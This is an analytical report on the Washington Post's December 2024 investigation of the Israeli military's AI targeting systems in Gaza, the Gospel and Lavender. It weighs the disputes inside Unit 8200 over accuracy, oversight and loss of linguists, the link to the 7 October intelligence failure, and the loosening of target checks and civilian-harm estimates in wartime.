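# The Washington Post's December 2024 report on disputes inside the Israeli military over AI targeting in Gaza

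## The report and the targeting system it described

On 29 December 2024 The Washington Post published Elizabeth Dwoskin's *Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza*, an investigation into the software that the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) used to find bombing targets in the Gaza Strip. Its central finding was a dispute among senior officers that began years before the war. They disagreed over whether intelligence from AI was accurate, whether anyone checked it enough, and whether enthusiasm for it had weakened older intelligence skills.

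Dwoskin interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the systems and obtained documents. Many spoke anonymously because Israeli law makes it a crime to describe military technology without government approval. Outsiders therefore cannot judge the anonymous sources for themselves, but the Post report usually gives the number of people behind a claim. Five people described the legal check on new targets before the war, three described how the military scored suspected militants, and two said AI kept the bombing going without a pause.

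The war followed the attack of 7 October 2023, in which Hamas-led fighters killed roughly 1,200 people in southern Israel, according to Israeli government figures reported by NPR in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023). The IDF responded with an air campaign that drew first on its target bank, a list of vetted places and people that it may strike. Unit 8200, which intercepts and analyses communications for the IDF, had kept such a list for years, with entries precise enough to give the floor of an apartment building. When the list ran low, the military turned to a program called the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) to add hundreds of targets quickly.

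Noah Sylvia of RUSI, a British defence institute, writes in *Israel's Targeting AI* that in earlier conflicts the air force had hit every target it knew of within a few weeks. The IDF created a targeting directorate in 2019 to build up its bank of targets before the next war, and Unit 8200's software was meant to speed up that work.

### How a target reached the bank

The targeting process started from a single database of military intelligence, which soldiers call the pool. Unit 8200 and the Mossad, Israel's spy agency, built it after the 2006 war against Hezbollah in Lebanon, in which intelligence units typically did not share what they knew with soldiers in the field. The targeting effort used intercepted calls and messages, satellite images, and signals from sensors on drones, on F-35 aircraft and underground. Unit 8200 matched these with phone numbers, social media profiles, known contacts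 and chat groups.

Hundreds of algorithms, each built for a narrow task, then searched this material. One checked thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas fighters used to hide their digging when they buried a rocket. Image recognition also picked out tiny changes in farmland over years of pictures, which might mean a new tunnel. A former military officer told the Post that the tools did a week's work in 30 minutes.

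The Gospel combines these programs' separate predictions, and an analyst can query it for suggested targets, mainly buildings, tunnels, rocket launchers and other physical sites. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, told Brumfiel that the system imitates what a group of intelligence officers used to do.

Before the war, an analyst had to corroborate each suggested target with at least two independent sources and keep updating the information afterwards. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the target under international law before it could enter the bank.

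Once a target was in the bank, an operational commander still had to decide whether to attack it, according to the military's own account, which the IDF (2024) published in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026. That decision requires an assessment of proportionality, the rule of war that expected civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The IDF's account and the Post's mostly agree on the earlier stages. The IDF also requires an analyst to examine the basis of each suggestion independently and an authorised intelligence officer to approve the result. However, it gives no minimum number of sources, so the two-source rule is known only from Dwoskin's interviews. Whether soldiers followed these procedures after 7 October is disputed.

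Accounts differ on how complete a suggestion is when the analyst receives it. The Post reported that the algorithms produce the coordinates of tunnels and rockets. RUSI's Sylvia doubted that any military would trust software that far, and thought the system more likely marks areas of interest while people build the actual target. The IDF similarly says the Gospel suggests physical objects for an analyst to focus on. In either case, the analyst starts with a machine's suggestion, and the safeguard is the work done after that.

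That work matters more because of how the Gospel was trained. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, which promotes military cooperation between Israel and the United States, studied an early trial in 2021. Brumfiel reports that the institute found the software had plenty of examples of targets but lacked examples of things that analysts had looked at and rejected, because the military had not kept them. Such training data would include many rocket launchers but few of the harmless objects that resemble them. Blaise Misztal, the institute's vice president for policy, said in 2023 that he hoped the military had since fixed the problem.

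### Lavender's scores

Three people told the Post that Unit 8200 developed a second program, Lavender, in 2020 and that it scores individuals in Gaza on how likely they are to belong to Hamas or to Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. Being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, frequently changing address and phone number, or appearing in Hamas's own files could raise the score.

The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander* gives some idea of how such a score is produced. It covers a public talk at Tel Aviv University by an officer it names as Colonel Yoav, the head of data science and AI in Unit 8200. According to Yoav, the unit starts with a known group and maps its members' close personal connections. It then calculates relevant features for each person, ranks the results and sets a threshold. The unit uses feedback from intelligence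 officers to improve the algorithm.

Human Rights Watch (2024) believes the tool in the talk was either Lavender or a program built on the same technology, and identifies the method as positive-unlabelled learning. The training data contain some people the military already suspects of being militants and a much larger population it has not classified. The algorithm looks for traits that the suspects share, then searches for those traits in everyone else. Because the unlabelled people are not confirmed civilians, the data provide no firm basis for counting false alarms. An officer also has to choose the cut-off score for classifying someone as a militant, and a lower cut-off brings in more militants along with more people who merely resemble them.

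The reported factors show how that resemblance can arise. A militant's cousin or neighbour might be in the same chat group. Changing address and phone may be a useful sign of evasion in peacetime, but on 13 October 2023 the IDF ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza, and after that a new address was little evidence of evasion.

The list of factors has partial support outside the Post's interviews. Human Rights Watch found the chat groups and the changes of phone and address in a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, the commander of Unit 8200, which describes a "target machine" much like Lavender. The IDF calls Lavender a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence on militants, and denies that it is a list of people whom the military may attack. In that description, the IDF neither confirms nor denies that Lavender produces a score. If Yoav was describing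 Lavender, as Human Rights Watch infers, the ranking and the thresholds are hard to reconcile with a plain database.

### How Unit 8200 built it

By early 2021, Unit 8200 had been experimenting with data science for more than seven years. It had collected more messages, emails and call logs than it could read. Israeli engineers tried out commercial programs that translated Arabic and Farsi messages and searched them for patterns. The unit's leaders also considered bringing in an outside company such as Palantir, the Silicon Valley data-analysis firm, but decided to write their own software.

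Sariel set out the project's doctrine in *The Human-Machine Team*, a book written in 2019 during a sabbatical at the National Defense University in Washington and published under a pen name. Sariel proposed target banks holding the names, locations and habits of thousands of suspects, and predicted that technology could replace 80% of foreign-language intelligence analysts within five years. Sariel also argued that people slowed the process in wartime, and that AI could "blast open" this "human bottleneck". Aviv Kohavi, then the IDF's chief of staff and an advocate of AI, chose Sariel in the summer of 2020 to lead Unit 8200, and Sariel took command in February 2021.

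The main programs predate Sariel's command. The Gospel won a military innovation award in 2020, according to Brumfiel, and Lavender dates from the same year. The Post report credits Sariel with championing the Gospel, and as commander Sariel reorganised the unit around such tools. Officers called the new divisions "AI factories". The military also bought cloud computing for an expected war with Hezbollah and built apps that brought intelligence to troops in the field. One of them, Map It, estimated in real time how many civilians a strike might hurt in an evacuated area.

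The first wartime use was in Gaza in May 2021, during an 11-day conflict that Israel called Operation Guardian of the Walls. The Post report mistakenly gives the month as June. Citing a talk at Tel Aviv University by Yoav, a Unit 8200 commander, Dwoskin writes that the IDF used data science to hit 450 targets. The Jerusalem Post's account of the talk gives the number as 200 new targets, as does Ynet, an Israeli news site. The larger number may include targets that the military already knew about and used the software to locate, but the three accounts don't make this clear.

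### How many targets

Kohavi supplied the best-known figures for the system's speed. In a June 2023 interview with Ynet, which The Jewish Press (2024) quotes, the recently retired general said the IDF used to produce 50 targets in Gaza in a year. In the May 2021 operation, he said, the new "machine" produced 100 in a day, and the IDF attacked half of them. At that pace, the IDF was producing targets at 730 times the earlier rate.

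The Post report presents the two figures as a comparison of targeting before and after the Gospel. Kohavi was describing the whole targeting directorate, which had hundreds of officers and soldiers as well as the software, so some of the increase came from extra staff. The figures also compare an ordinary year with a few days of war, when finding targets in Gaza was the directorate's most urgent task.

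Other estimates are much lower, including one of Kohavi's own. In November 2022, Kohavi said that a year's worth of targets now took "a month or two, depending on the arena", as JNS's *IDF identifies ‘as many targets in a month as it did’* reported. That is a 6- to 12-fold increase across all fronts. Yoav's 200 new targets in ten days come to 20 a day, a fifth of Kohavi's rate for the same operation, though Yoav may have counted only what Unit 8200's own tools found. Mimran told Brumfiel that 20 officers might once have produced 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, while the Gospel and its related systems could suggest about 200 in 10 to 12 days, which is 50 to 120 times faster. All of these sources agree that production sped up enormously, but none gives the share of targets that turned out to be what the software had predicted.

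The Post report states that the IDF announced on 2 November 2023 that the Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets, the largest number in circulation. Other accounts of the announcement do not support so broad a claim. Van der Hoeven's *AI picks targets in Gaza war* paraphrases the military's web statement, giving 12,000 as the number of targets attacked in Gaza and describing the Gospel as a tool that helps to produce targets quickly. The Times of Israel likewise reported 12,000 as the total struck since the war began, and said separately that the directorate had identified about 1,200 new targets during the ground offensive, then less than a week old. The day before, the IDF (2023) had put the total struck at 11,000.

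Newspapers interpreted these totals differently. The Jerusalem Post's headline, *IDF uses AI to strike over 11,000 terror target in Gaza*, attributed the whole total to AI. The Guardian, in an article that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduces, treated 12,000 as the number of targets identified and did not claim that the IDF had struck them all.

The Gospel's share of the targets struck is unknown. Ynet's *Seek and destroy* reported that the directorate entered the war with several thousand targets in Gaza and was producing about 150 more a day. At that rate it would have produced some 4,000 new targets in the 27 days to 2 November, a third of the number struck. This estimate doesn't show how many targets the Gospel suggested, because analysts may have found some of the new ones without it, and it may have suggested some of the old ones at any time since 2021.

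Twelve thousand strikes in 27 days is about 440 a day. *Over 11,000 terrorist targets struck in Gaza since war erupted* (IANS, 2023) gave the same average for the first 25 days. Adam Raz, an Israeli historian who has interviewed soldiers about Unit 8200's use of AI, calculated a far higher rate for the Post of roughly two targets a minute at the height of the bombing. At that rate, or 2,880 a day, the IDF would have reached 12,000 in a little over four days, so Raz's figure can only apply to short bursts.

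## The argument inside Israeli intelligence over relying on AI

According to The Washington Post, the senior officers who distrusted this system complained that the software misread Arabic, that commanders could not tell its findings from those of a human analyst, and that in building it, Unit 8200 had pushed out people and dropped habits that the unit needed. The Post attributes each claim to between one and three people. These counts can't be added together, because two unnamed "former senior military leaders" are the source for several claims and may be the same pair each time.

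### Errors in Arabic

Two former military leaders described an internal audit that found some of the AI tools for Arabic failed to understand important slang words and phrases. Two people also told the Post that an audit had found a language-processing tool less accurate than a human officer would have been. Both accounts may refer to the same audit. Neither includes a date or an error rate.

One person familiar with the work gave an example of how such errors arise. Hamas operatives often used *batikh*, the Arabic word for watermelon, as code for a bomb. The software could find the word in a conversation but couldn't determine whether the speakers meant the fruit, which depends on who is talking and what they have discussed before. "Do I really want to hear about every watermelon in Gaza?" the person asked. Flagging every use of the word would bury analysts in harmless calls, but ignoring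 it would mean missing the calls about bombs.

Unit 8200 later tried to solve the problem with a much larger model. In March 2025, the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972, working with the Hebrew outlet Local Call and the Guardian, described the project in *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*. Three Israeli security sources confirmed that the unit was building a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. One said its training material totaled 100 billion words of Arabic, obtained partly through surveillance of Palestinians.

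Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, an intelligence officer who claimed to lead the project, said in a little-noticed 2024 lecture that it was needed because existing models could handle the standard Arabic of newspapers and literature but not the spoken dialects. Very few transcripts of everyday speech exist online, so even a call about meeting someone outside a school was valuable for training. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected that the army was taking the private conversations of people who were not suspected of anything to train a tool that might later cast suspicion on them.

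+972 Magazine could not establish whether the army had started using the model. Ynetnews' *How IDF's Unit 8200 leverages AI to enhance targeted strikes, locate hostages* summarises a New York Times investigation that described an Arabic chatbot, probably the same project. Analysts used it to study reactions in Arabic-speaking countries after Israel killed the Hezbollah leader Hassan Nasrallah in September 2024. The chatbot sometimes missed modern slang or produced pictures of pipes instead of weapons, and officers who specialised in dialects had to correct it. Although it was built to understand spoken Arabic, it still had the weakness that the audit had found in other tools, and Unit 8200 had reportedly been cutting the kind of specialists who could fix it.

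The IDF told +972 that professionals oversee a rigorous process to make its intelligence as accurate as possible. According to The Guardian's *Israel/OPT* (2025), the IDF did not respond when the newspaper asked how Unit 8200 prevents its models from making inaccuracies and biases worse.

Smaller language models were already widely used to transcribe and translate intercepted calls. The magazine +972 reported that commanders in the West Bank can read the results in Hebrew without going through Unit 8200's language centres. This is much faster, but a commander who knows no Arabic cannot notice a mistranslation.

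### Findings without a label

One former senior official told the Post that senior commanders also had difficulty evaluating findings in the intelligence reports they received, because the reports did not indicate whether a finding came from a human analyst or an AI system. "Everything was treated as the same," said another, who doubted that even the person preparing the report knew the difference.

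People and programs make different kinds of mistakes. An informant may lie or repeat a rumour, while a program may miss slang. A commander who knows that a finding came from an Arabic-processing tool can ask a linguist to listen to the call before anyone acts on the finding. Without knowing the source, the commander has to trust every finding equally, which means trusting a weak algorithm too much or a good analyst too little.

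Missing labels could also weaken corroboration. Two findings in a report may seem to support each other independently when two programs drew them from the same misread phone call.

An analyst could double-click on a prediction and see the data that had led to it. But this helped only the analyst, because the commander was reading a summary and had no particular reason to send someone back to check one item in it.

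### A unit of engineers

Three people told the Post that Sariel and other intelligence leaders had reorganised Unit 8200 around engineers. They said these leaders had cut the number of Arabic specialists, removed several commanders they considered resistant to AI, and disbanded some groups that did not work on data mining. "This was an AI factory," one former military leader said. "The man was replaced by the machine." Two people said former commanders had met to share their worries about a "religious attitude toward AI" in the unit.

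According to one person, engineering and technical staff made up 60% of the unit by 7 October 2023, twice their share a decade earlier. That doesn't prove that the unit lost linguists. Everyone else's share would have fallen from 70% to 40%, but their number would have stayed the same if the unit had grown by three-quarters. The claim that the unit cut linguists depends on the three people, who gave no number.

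The Jerusalem Post independently reported much the same shift, but it spreads the blame more widely. On 8 October 2023, four former commanders of Unit 8200 met at the request of the commander at the time, whom the newspaper calls "Y" and who must be Sariel. One side accused Sariel and other senior officers of personal and even criminal negligence, while the other traced the failure to decisions made long before he took over. Dani Harari, whom Sariel appointed to investigate, mostly agreed with the second side. His team concluded that the unit's intelligence centre had been losing influence under earlier commanders, while automated processing took over work from translators.

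Sariel chose Harari as the investigator, so Harari is not an ideal judge of Sariel's responsibility, but the dates partly support Harari's view. The share of engineers doubled over ten years, and Sariel commanded the unit for only the last two years and eight months of that period. The military had already closed TELEM, its programme for promoting Arabic in Israeli schools, in about 2019, a decision The Jerusalem Post attributes to budget cuts.

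Critics thought the most serious loss was Unit 8200's "culture of warning", under which even junior analysts could take a concern straight to top commanders. Two former senior military leaders said the emphasis on technology had eroded it. The Jerusalem Post suggests one way this could have happened. The unit used to select important intelligence and take it to the people who needed it, but once everything went into the pool, those people were supposed to find it themselves. A warning could then go unread because nobody was responsible for making sure a general saw it, even if no algorithm had made an error.

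### The case for the technology

Without a program to read them, even an imperfect one, many of the messages that Unit 8200 collected would probably have gone unread. Supporters also argue that a small country with powerful enemies needs a technological advantage. Blaise Misztal told the Post that the faster Israel finds and destroys enemy capabilities, the shorter a war will be and the fewer people it will kill.

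Misztal also said that when the military briefed him in 2021, it stressed that it had rigorous systems for checking targeting recommendations. This is second-hand evidence from before the war, and it came from officers presenting their own programme. Some of his other recollections support the critics. He said officers believed their sensors gave them a very good picture of what was happening inside Gaza, and that after the May 2021 conflict all the senior commanders wanted to talk about was "the world's first AI war".

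Tal Mimran, the former IDF legal adviser, is between the two camps. He thinks Western militaries have to adopt AI to compete with rivals such as China, but he worries about its accuracy when people use it under the pressure of war. He called AI a game-changer for pace but said he did not think it was one for quality.

### Whether the focus on AI helped Hamas achieve surprise

Two former senior commanders claimed that the intense focus on AI was a significant reason the 7 October attack caught Israel off guard. They gave the example of an experienced analyst who had uncovered Hamas's plan to break through the border but could not get a meeting with Unit 8200's top commanders in time.

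The analyst is almost certainly V., a non-commissioned officer in the unit. Israeli intelligence obtained the plan, known as Jericho Wall, in March 2022. According to the Jerusalem Post's report on the IDF's own inquiry, only V. raised the alarm about it. She had followed Hamas drills and listened to fighters talk about killing everyone in certain Israeli villages. In late September or early October 2023, she warned senior intelligence officers by email that this was "no longer a plan only on paper" (quoted in Hanauer and Connell, 2024, *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*). A lieutenant colonel replied that her warnings sounded imaginary.

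That officer was the intelligence chief of the Gaza Division, outside Unit 8200. According to The Jerusalem Post, he either did not pass V.'s warnings to the head of military intelligence or passed them on vaguely on 3 October. Her rank counted against her, and so did being in a unit that was supposed to collect intelligence and leave the analysis to others. The IDF dismissed the division's intelligence officer in September 2026 (Swan, 2026, *IDF dismisses Gaza Division intelligence officer over October 7 failures*).

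Hanauer and Connell, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that advises the US government, argue instead that Israel had plenty of warning but its leaders refused to believe it. The leaders were convinced that Hamas preferred governing Gaza to fighting, and they had moved intelligence resources to other threats. A rigid hierarchy also stifled dissent, particularly from female analysts and border sentries. On this account, the leaders would have dismissed the warnings even if Unit 8200 had not reorganised itself around AI.

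The IDF's inquiries of February 2025 reached largely the same conclusion. They found that the belief that Hamas was deterred was deeply entrenched and that nobody had systematically tried to challenge it, as Zitun reports in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*. A later panel under the retired general Sami Turgeman listed a "lack of engagement" with Jericho Wall among the problems behind the disaster, according to the journalist Yaakov Lappin.

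The night before the attack also fits this explanation. Officials received at least five warning signs, including the activation of dozens of mobile phone SIM cards in Gaza, and found a harmless reason for each, according to Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion*. Eyal and Ben Kimon (2026), in *October 7*, add that Hamas's military chief, Mohammed Deif, had entered an emergency shelter.

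However, disbelief can't explain everything, because some of the most senior commanders never received the warning. Herzi Halevi, then chief of staff, first heard of Jericho Wall two weeks after the war began, Zitun writes. Shlomi Binder, who ran the Operations Division on 7 October, had never been told of the plan either, according to Ynetnews' *IDF operations chief left in the dark on Hamas’ Oct. 7 plan*. The two former commanders' argument is most convincing here, because V. might have reached someone willing to act if she could have gone over the Gaza Division's head. Even then, the outcome is uncertain, since she had never predicted a date. The commanders also did not explain how AI, rather than rank or ordinary bureaucracy, kept her from getting the meeting.

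There is better evidence that relying on technology in general did harm. Intelligence officials told The Jerusalem Post that many of their officers were highly trained in technology, but too few understood how committed Islamists think. The Center for Israel Education (2025) lists overreliance on technological surveillance among the inquiry's findings. Jones and Geist Pinfold, in *Israel and the Politics of Intelligence Failure on 7 October*, blame both deference to the prime minister's assumptions and too much reliance on technical intelligence. But technical intelligence includes phone taps and border sensors, which armies used long before machine learning. In 2012, well before Unit 8200's AI factories, Israel also stopped the IDF from running spies in Gaza and left that work to the Shin Bet, the domestic security service.

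AI probably did more damage by making Israeli leaders overconfident. After the May 2021 conflict, Kohavi and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu concluded that Hamas had learned how badly the new AI-based warfare could hurt it, according to The Jerusalem Post. The IDF believed it had destroyed 100 kilometres of tunnels, but later found that it had destroyed only 25 kilometres of a 500-kilometre network. Overestimating the damage gave leaders one more reason to think Hamas would not risk another war. Hamas encouraged this belief by staying out of two rounds of fighting in 2022 and 2023, and the new border wall made Israel feel safer. The newspaper also reported that Kohavi never expected deterrence to last indefinitely.

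The focus on AI was therefore plausibly one of several causes. The two commanders' claim that it was a significant reason for the surprise goes further than the published findings.

### Sariel's departure and the reforms

Sariel announced his resignation in September 2024, three months before the Post report appeared. In a letter to his subordinates, which Fabian quotes in *'I did not fulfill my mission'*, he accepted personal responsibility. He also wrote that Unit 8200 had produced and distributed detailed information about Hamas's plan, but that this had not overturned the assumptions of the unit or its partners. His explanation is close to Hanauer and Connell's, though he had an obvious interest in giving it. Fabian also mentions a Channel 12 report that Sariel had neglected a system for warning of attacks.

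In February 2025, about two weeks before he was due to hand over command, Sariel told 600 officers that he had failed and asked for forgiveness. He referred them to a 148-page report on Unit 8200's mistakes, and criticised the IDF's inquiry for not examining how the failure had spread through the military, as Yehoshua writes in *October 7 was not an accident*. After retiring from the IDF, Sariel founded a company that makes AI education software for schools, according to The Yeshiva World's *EX-8200 CHIEF*.

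The intelligence directorate has since reversed some of the changes the critics complained about. Binder, who took charge of it in August 2024, ordered Islamic studies for all its personnel and Arabic training for half of them, with a target date of 2026. JNS's *IDF overhauls Arabic, Islamic training after Oct. 7 failures* reports that the requirements extend to Unit 8200's cyber specialists and that the unit will run a revived TELEM. The head of the intelligence corps' language school said in 2025 that the war had shown that it was wrong to think technology could replace people in language work, according to Ynetnews' *'Machines can't replace people'*.

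Binder also approved a large expansion of the directorate's "Red Team", a small department that argues against the prevailing assessment. The Jerusalem Post reported that it would grow to the size of a brigade and second-guess almost all the work of Unit 8200 and the analysis division. The inquiry recommended creating a post solely to warn of a general war. By July 2026, intelligence officials said that willingness to listen to low-ranking dissenters was essential to preventing the next failure, according to Israel National News' *The quiet revolution in Military Intelligence* (2026). In October 2026 the new chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, honoured V. for her warnings, as Kempinski (2026) reported in *IDF honors Unit 8200 officer who warned before Oct. 7*.

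None of this has slowed the adoption of AI. Ben Kimon (2026) writes in *Military Intelligence moves to the battlefield* that the same reform of military intelligence includes new tools that shorten the time between finding a target and firing at it. Elsewhere in the IDF, a new AI division has built Genie, a chatbot that summarises classified documents and answers commanders' questions. Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives* reported in March 2026 that target production had expanded dramatically and that more than 15,000 targets had been struck in 15 days in the war with Iran. That is more than 1,000 a day, over twice the average in the first weeks in Gaza, though the count may include American strikes. In November 2026 Zamir said that the IDF must become a world leader in AI and robotics, according to The Yeshiva World's *AI REVOLUTION*.

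These reforms address the shortage of linguists and the treatment of dissent. The complaint that intelligence reports do not identify which findings came from AI has received less attention, even though commanders now get more of their information from software. None of these accounts mentions a rule requiring such labels.

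## Looser checks in wartime and the military's answer

Soldiers and officers told The Washington Post that the IDF relaxed its checks on targets after 7 October 2023, and the IDF accepts that some of its rules changed. In reply to a New York Times article about the first weeks of the war, the IDF (2025) wrote that the Hamas invasion "required an immediate adjustment of the relevant operational regulations". It maintained that every commander still had to obey the laws of war. The disagreement is mainly about how much the IDF relaxed its checks and whether soldiers followed the rules that remained.

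### Confirming Lavender's suggestions

Two people told The Washington Post that when the war began, the IDF started requiring one piece of human-derived intelligence instead of two to confirm a suggestion from Lavender.

A hypothetical example shows how much requiring a second piece of intelligence can matter. Suppose Lavender has wrongly flagged 100 civilians, and any single piece of intelligence wrongly seems to confirm one in five of them. If the rules require no corroboration, all 100 remain targets. If they require one piece, 20 do, and if they require two independent pieces, four do.

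One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza Division attacked people without confirming Lavender's predictions at all. Another person said that at certain times soldiers only had to check that the target was male. This check might reveal that a militant's wife was using his phone, but not whether a man was a militant. The same person said "they cut the work in half - which is okay, because it's war", but objected that they "sometimes cut all the work".

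Soldiers also used facial recognition to find the people Lavender had flagged. They obtained live photographs of people in their homes, by a method the soldier declined to describe, and compared them with pictures of Hamas members in Lavender's database. The matches seemed accurate, but some soldiers worried that nobody was checking whether the person was still active in Hamas. The soldier said that some of the people in the photographs might have been relatives, and that commanders accepted that those relatives would die too.

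In its June 2024 paper on data technologies, last reworded on 19 October 2026, the IDF says an analyst can't identify someone as a terrorist solely because that person is listed in Lavender. Three of the more than 100 people the New York Times interviewed said some units relied on Lavender alone. The IDF replied in January 2025 that it was unaware of such cases and that they would breach its protocols. It added that the three might not have known about a commander's later check.

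That reply addresses strikes with no corroboration, but not the reported cut from two corroborating pieces to one. A strike with one corroborating piece would not depend on Lavender alone, so it would comply with the published rule. Human Rights Watch points out that the laws of war presume a person is a civilian, which puts the burden of proof on the attacker.

### Time spent on each suggestion

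The Washington Post reported that about 300 soldiers ran the target factory around the clock in the early days of the war. Many of the analysts had to vet suggestions from the Gospel and Lavender, and vetting took anywhere from three minutes to five hours. The Post gives no average, so it is unclear how often vetting took only three minutes. That may have been enough time to check a rocket launcher that analysts already had on file, but it would hardly have been enough to listen to the phone calls behind a Lavender score.

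In *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by RUSI in July 2024, Noah Sylvia argued that the large number of targets made it less likely that people had thoroughly analysed each one. He also doubted that a military lawyer had rigorously examined every strike.

The staffing figure weakens the first of these arguments. If the 300 soldiers worked in three equal shifts and half of them vetted suggestions, they had 1,200 hours a day for vetting. The IDF struck about 440 targets a day in the first 27 days of the war, so analysts would have had nearly three hours for each, even if they had vetted all of them during those weeks. However, they also had to vet suggestions they rejected, and the number of those is not public. With 5,000 suggestions a day, they would have had about 14 minutes for each. The Post's figure doesn't cover the lawyers, so it doesn't address Sylvia's doubt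 about them.

The IDF's published rules give no minimum time for vetting. Its answer is that the analyst's work is only the beginning. In September 2026, after the documentary *NAZA* accused it of careless targeting, a military official described seven stages to i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026):

1. Analysts gather and compare intelligence.
2. A separate intelligence officer verifies it and decides whether to designate a target.
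3. Planners choose the weapon, the timing and the intended effect.
4. Independent military lawyers review the plan and can impose conditions or send it back.
5. An operational commander weighs the expected civilian harm against the military advantage.
6. Soldiers check new surveillance or intelligence before the strike, and can change or cancel it.
7. A separate unit assesses the results.

The official said the film's interviewees served only in the first stage, so they could not know what happened to their estimates afterwards. Planners might choose a smaller target or a different weapon, or learn that more residents had left.

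This is a reasonable objection to testimony about how many civilians a strike killed, but it is less convincing on mistaken identity. Only the second stage is explicitly for rechecking the intelligence behind a target. Planners and lawyers mostly deal with how to carry out the strike and whether it would be legal. Drone footage can show children in a courtyard but seldom whether a man belongs to Hamas. A commander in the fifth stage could question the identification, but the Post's sources said that reports to senior commanders did not distinguish AI findings from human ones.

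### Counting civilians by their phones

Before a strike, the IDF makes a collateral damage estimate, the number of civilians it expects the strike to harm. Two people told The Washington Post that in this war software counted the civilians in an area by combining image recognition on drone footage with signals from smartphones. One soldier described a much simpler calculation, which his unit had orders to use for a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza:

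occupancy rate = people now in the district ÷ people who normally live there

The numerator was the number of phones connected to a nearby cell tower. If the result was 25% or less, the software showed a green light, and the building could be referred to a commander, who decided whether to bomb it.

Suppose a district normally has 4,000 residents and the tower detects 800 phones. That is 20%, so the building is marked green. But if a third of the people still there have no working phone, the 800 phones represent only two-thirds of them. The district then has 1,200 people, or 30% of its usual population, and the building should not have been marked green.

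The soldier was stunned by how simple the analysis was. He said it ignored phones that were off or out of power and children too young to have one. The error could be larger than in the example. Human Rights Watch cites 1,041,198 active mobile subscriptions in Gaza before the war, about one for every two people. If the software counted each phone as one person, a reading of 25% could mean half the residents were at home. Israel had also cut Gaza's power lines, and the territory's only power station had stopped working, so many people could not charge their phones.

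The denominator of the occupancy rate was uncertain too. In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found data that the IDF had apparently published by mistake in the code of its evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks, with population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm what the military used the figures for. If the military used them to calculate occupancy rates, the rates would be too high for blocks that had grown since the census, which is the safer error, and too low for blocks that had shrunk.

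Even if a district average is accurate, a single building can differ greatly from it. At 20% occupancy, a block of flats with 100 residents should have 20 people inside, but it might be empty, or 100 people might have gathered there because it has a basement. A percentage also doesn't show how many people are at risk. At 25%, a tower with 200 residents and a house with eight are both green, although the tower contains 50 people and the house contains two.

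The soldier said that without AI the military might have phoned residents to ask whether they were home, which would have been slower but more accurate. An anonymous interviewee in *NAZA* described a map on which soldiers could select a building and see how many people a strike might harm. According to Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026), he said the system held detailed information about the residents of particular flats.

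In its January 2025 reply, the IDF called the criticism of its use of neighbourhood evacuation rates "partial and flawed", but did not deny that it sometimes relied on those rates. It wrote that its methods had been highly accurate, without giving figures, and that it added precautions such as visual surveillance when it could. It conceded that better measures were not feasible in some phases of the war. It argued that this was legal because the law judges a commander on the information reasonably available at the time.

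Lack of time could explain why nobody phoned the residents of 50 buildings, but not why the military failed to allow for missing phones. The power cuts made that problem easy to foresee, and the military could have corrected for it by multiplying the count by a fixed number.

### How many civilians a strike could endanger

The Post also reported that the IDF had raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept. According to Mimran, the former IDF legal adviser, the limit in 2014 was one civilian for a high-level militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli organisation that collects soldiers' testimony, put the limit in this war at about 15 for a low-level Hamas member and "exponentially higher" for more senior ones. The New York Times reported a limit of 20. The change is larger than the difference between these numbers, because killing a senior militant normally brings a greater military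 advantage, so proportionality permits more civilian harm.

The IDF says these numbers determine who may approve a strike and were never permission to cause that much harm. By its account, if the expected harm exceeds the threshold, a more senior commander must decide, and whoever decides must still assess whether that particular strike is proportionate. The IDF denied that its directives had ever given automatic approval for endangering a fixed number of civilians, "such as 20 in a strike against a junior operative", according to Ben Kimon (2026), in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*. It also said in 2025 that it had never authorised an attack solely on one Hamas commander when it expected the attack to endanger more than 100 people.

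Retired American commanders made a similar defence in The Cipher Brief's *Correcting the Record on the IDF and Lethal Targeting*. They accepted that early in the war the IDF let tactical commanders approve strikes with higher expected civilian casualties than before, and that it tightened the rules in November 2023. But they objected that the New York Times had treated the thresholds as quotas and not counted the strikes commanders cancelled.

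Under this explanation, the IDF's denial and the reported numbers can both be true, because an officer with authority to endanger 20 civilians doesn't have to use it. But the American commanders also argued that thresholds protect civilians by giving the riskiest decisions to the most experienced people. By the same reasoning, raising the thresholds removed that protection from many strikes.

In practice, a limit on a commander's authority can also serve as permission for strikes that fall within it. Sylvia suggested that, with so many strikes, legal advice may have amounted to checking whether the predicted deaths were within the acceptable number. American forces had a similar cut-off in Iraq and Afghanistan, though he says Western militaries tolerated far fewer deaths. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reported that the IDF has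 sometimes set a formula for the acceptable number of civilian deaths per Hamas official, though never as an automatic approval. Such a formula is closer to the soldiers' accounts than a rule about which commander decides.

### Whether human approval is enough

The IDF told the Post it was "off the mark" to claim that its use of AI endangers lives. It argued that compiling information more effectively makes targeting more accurate, and that the tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage. An intelligence official added that an officer must sign off on any recommendation from the tools.

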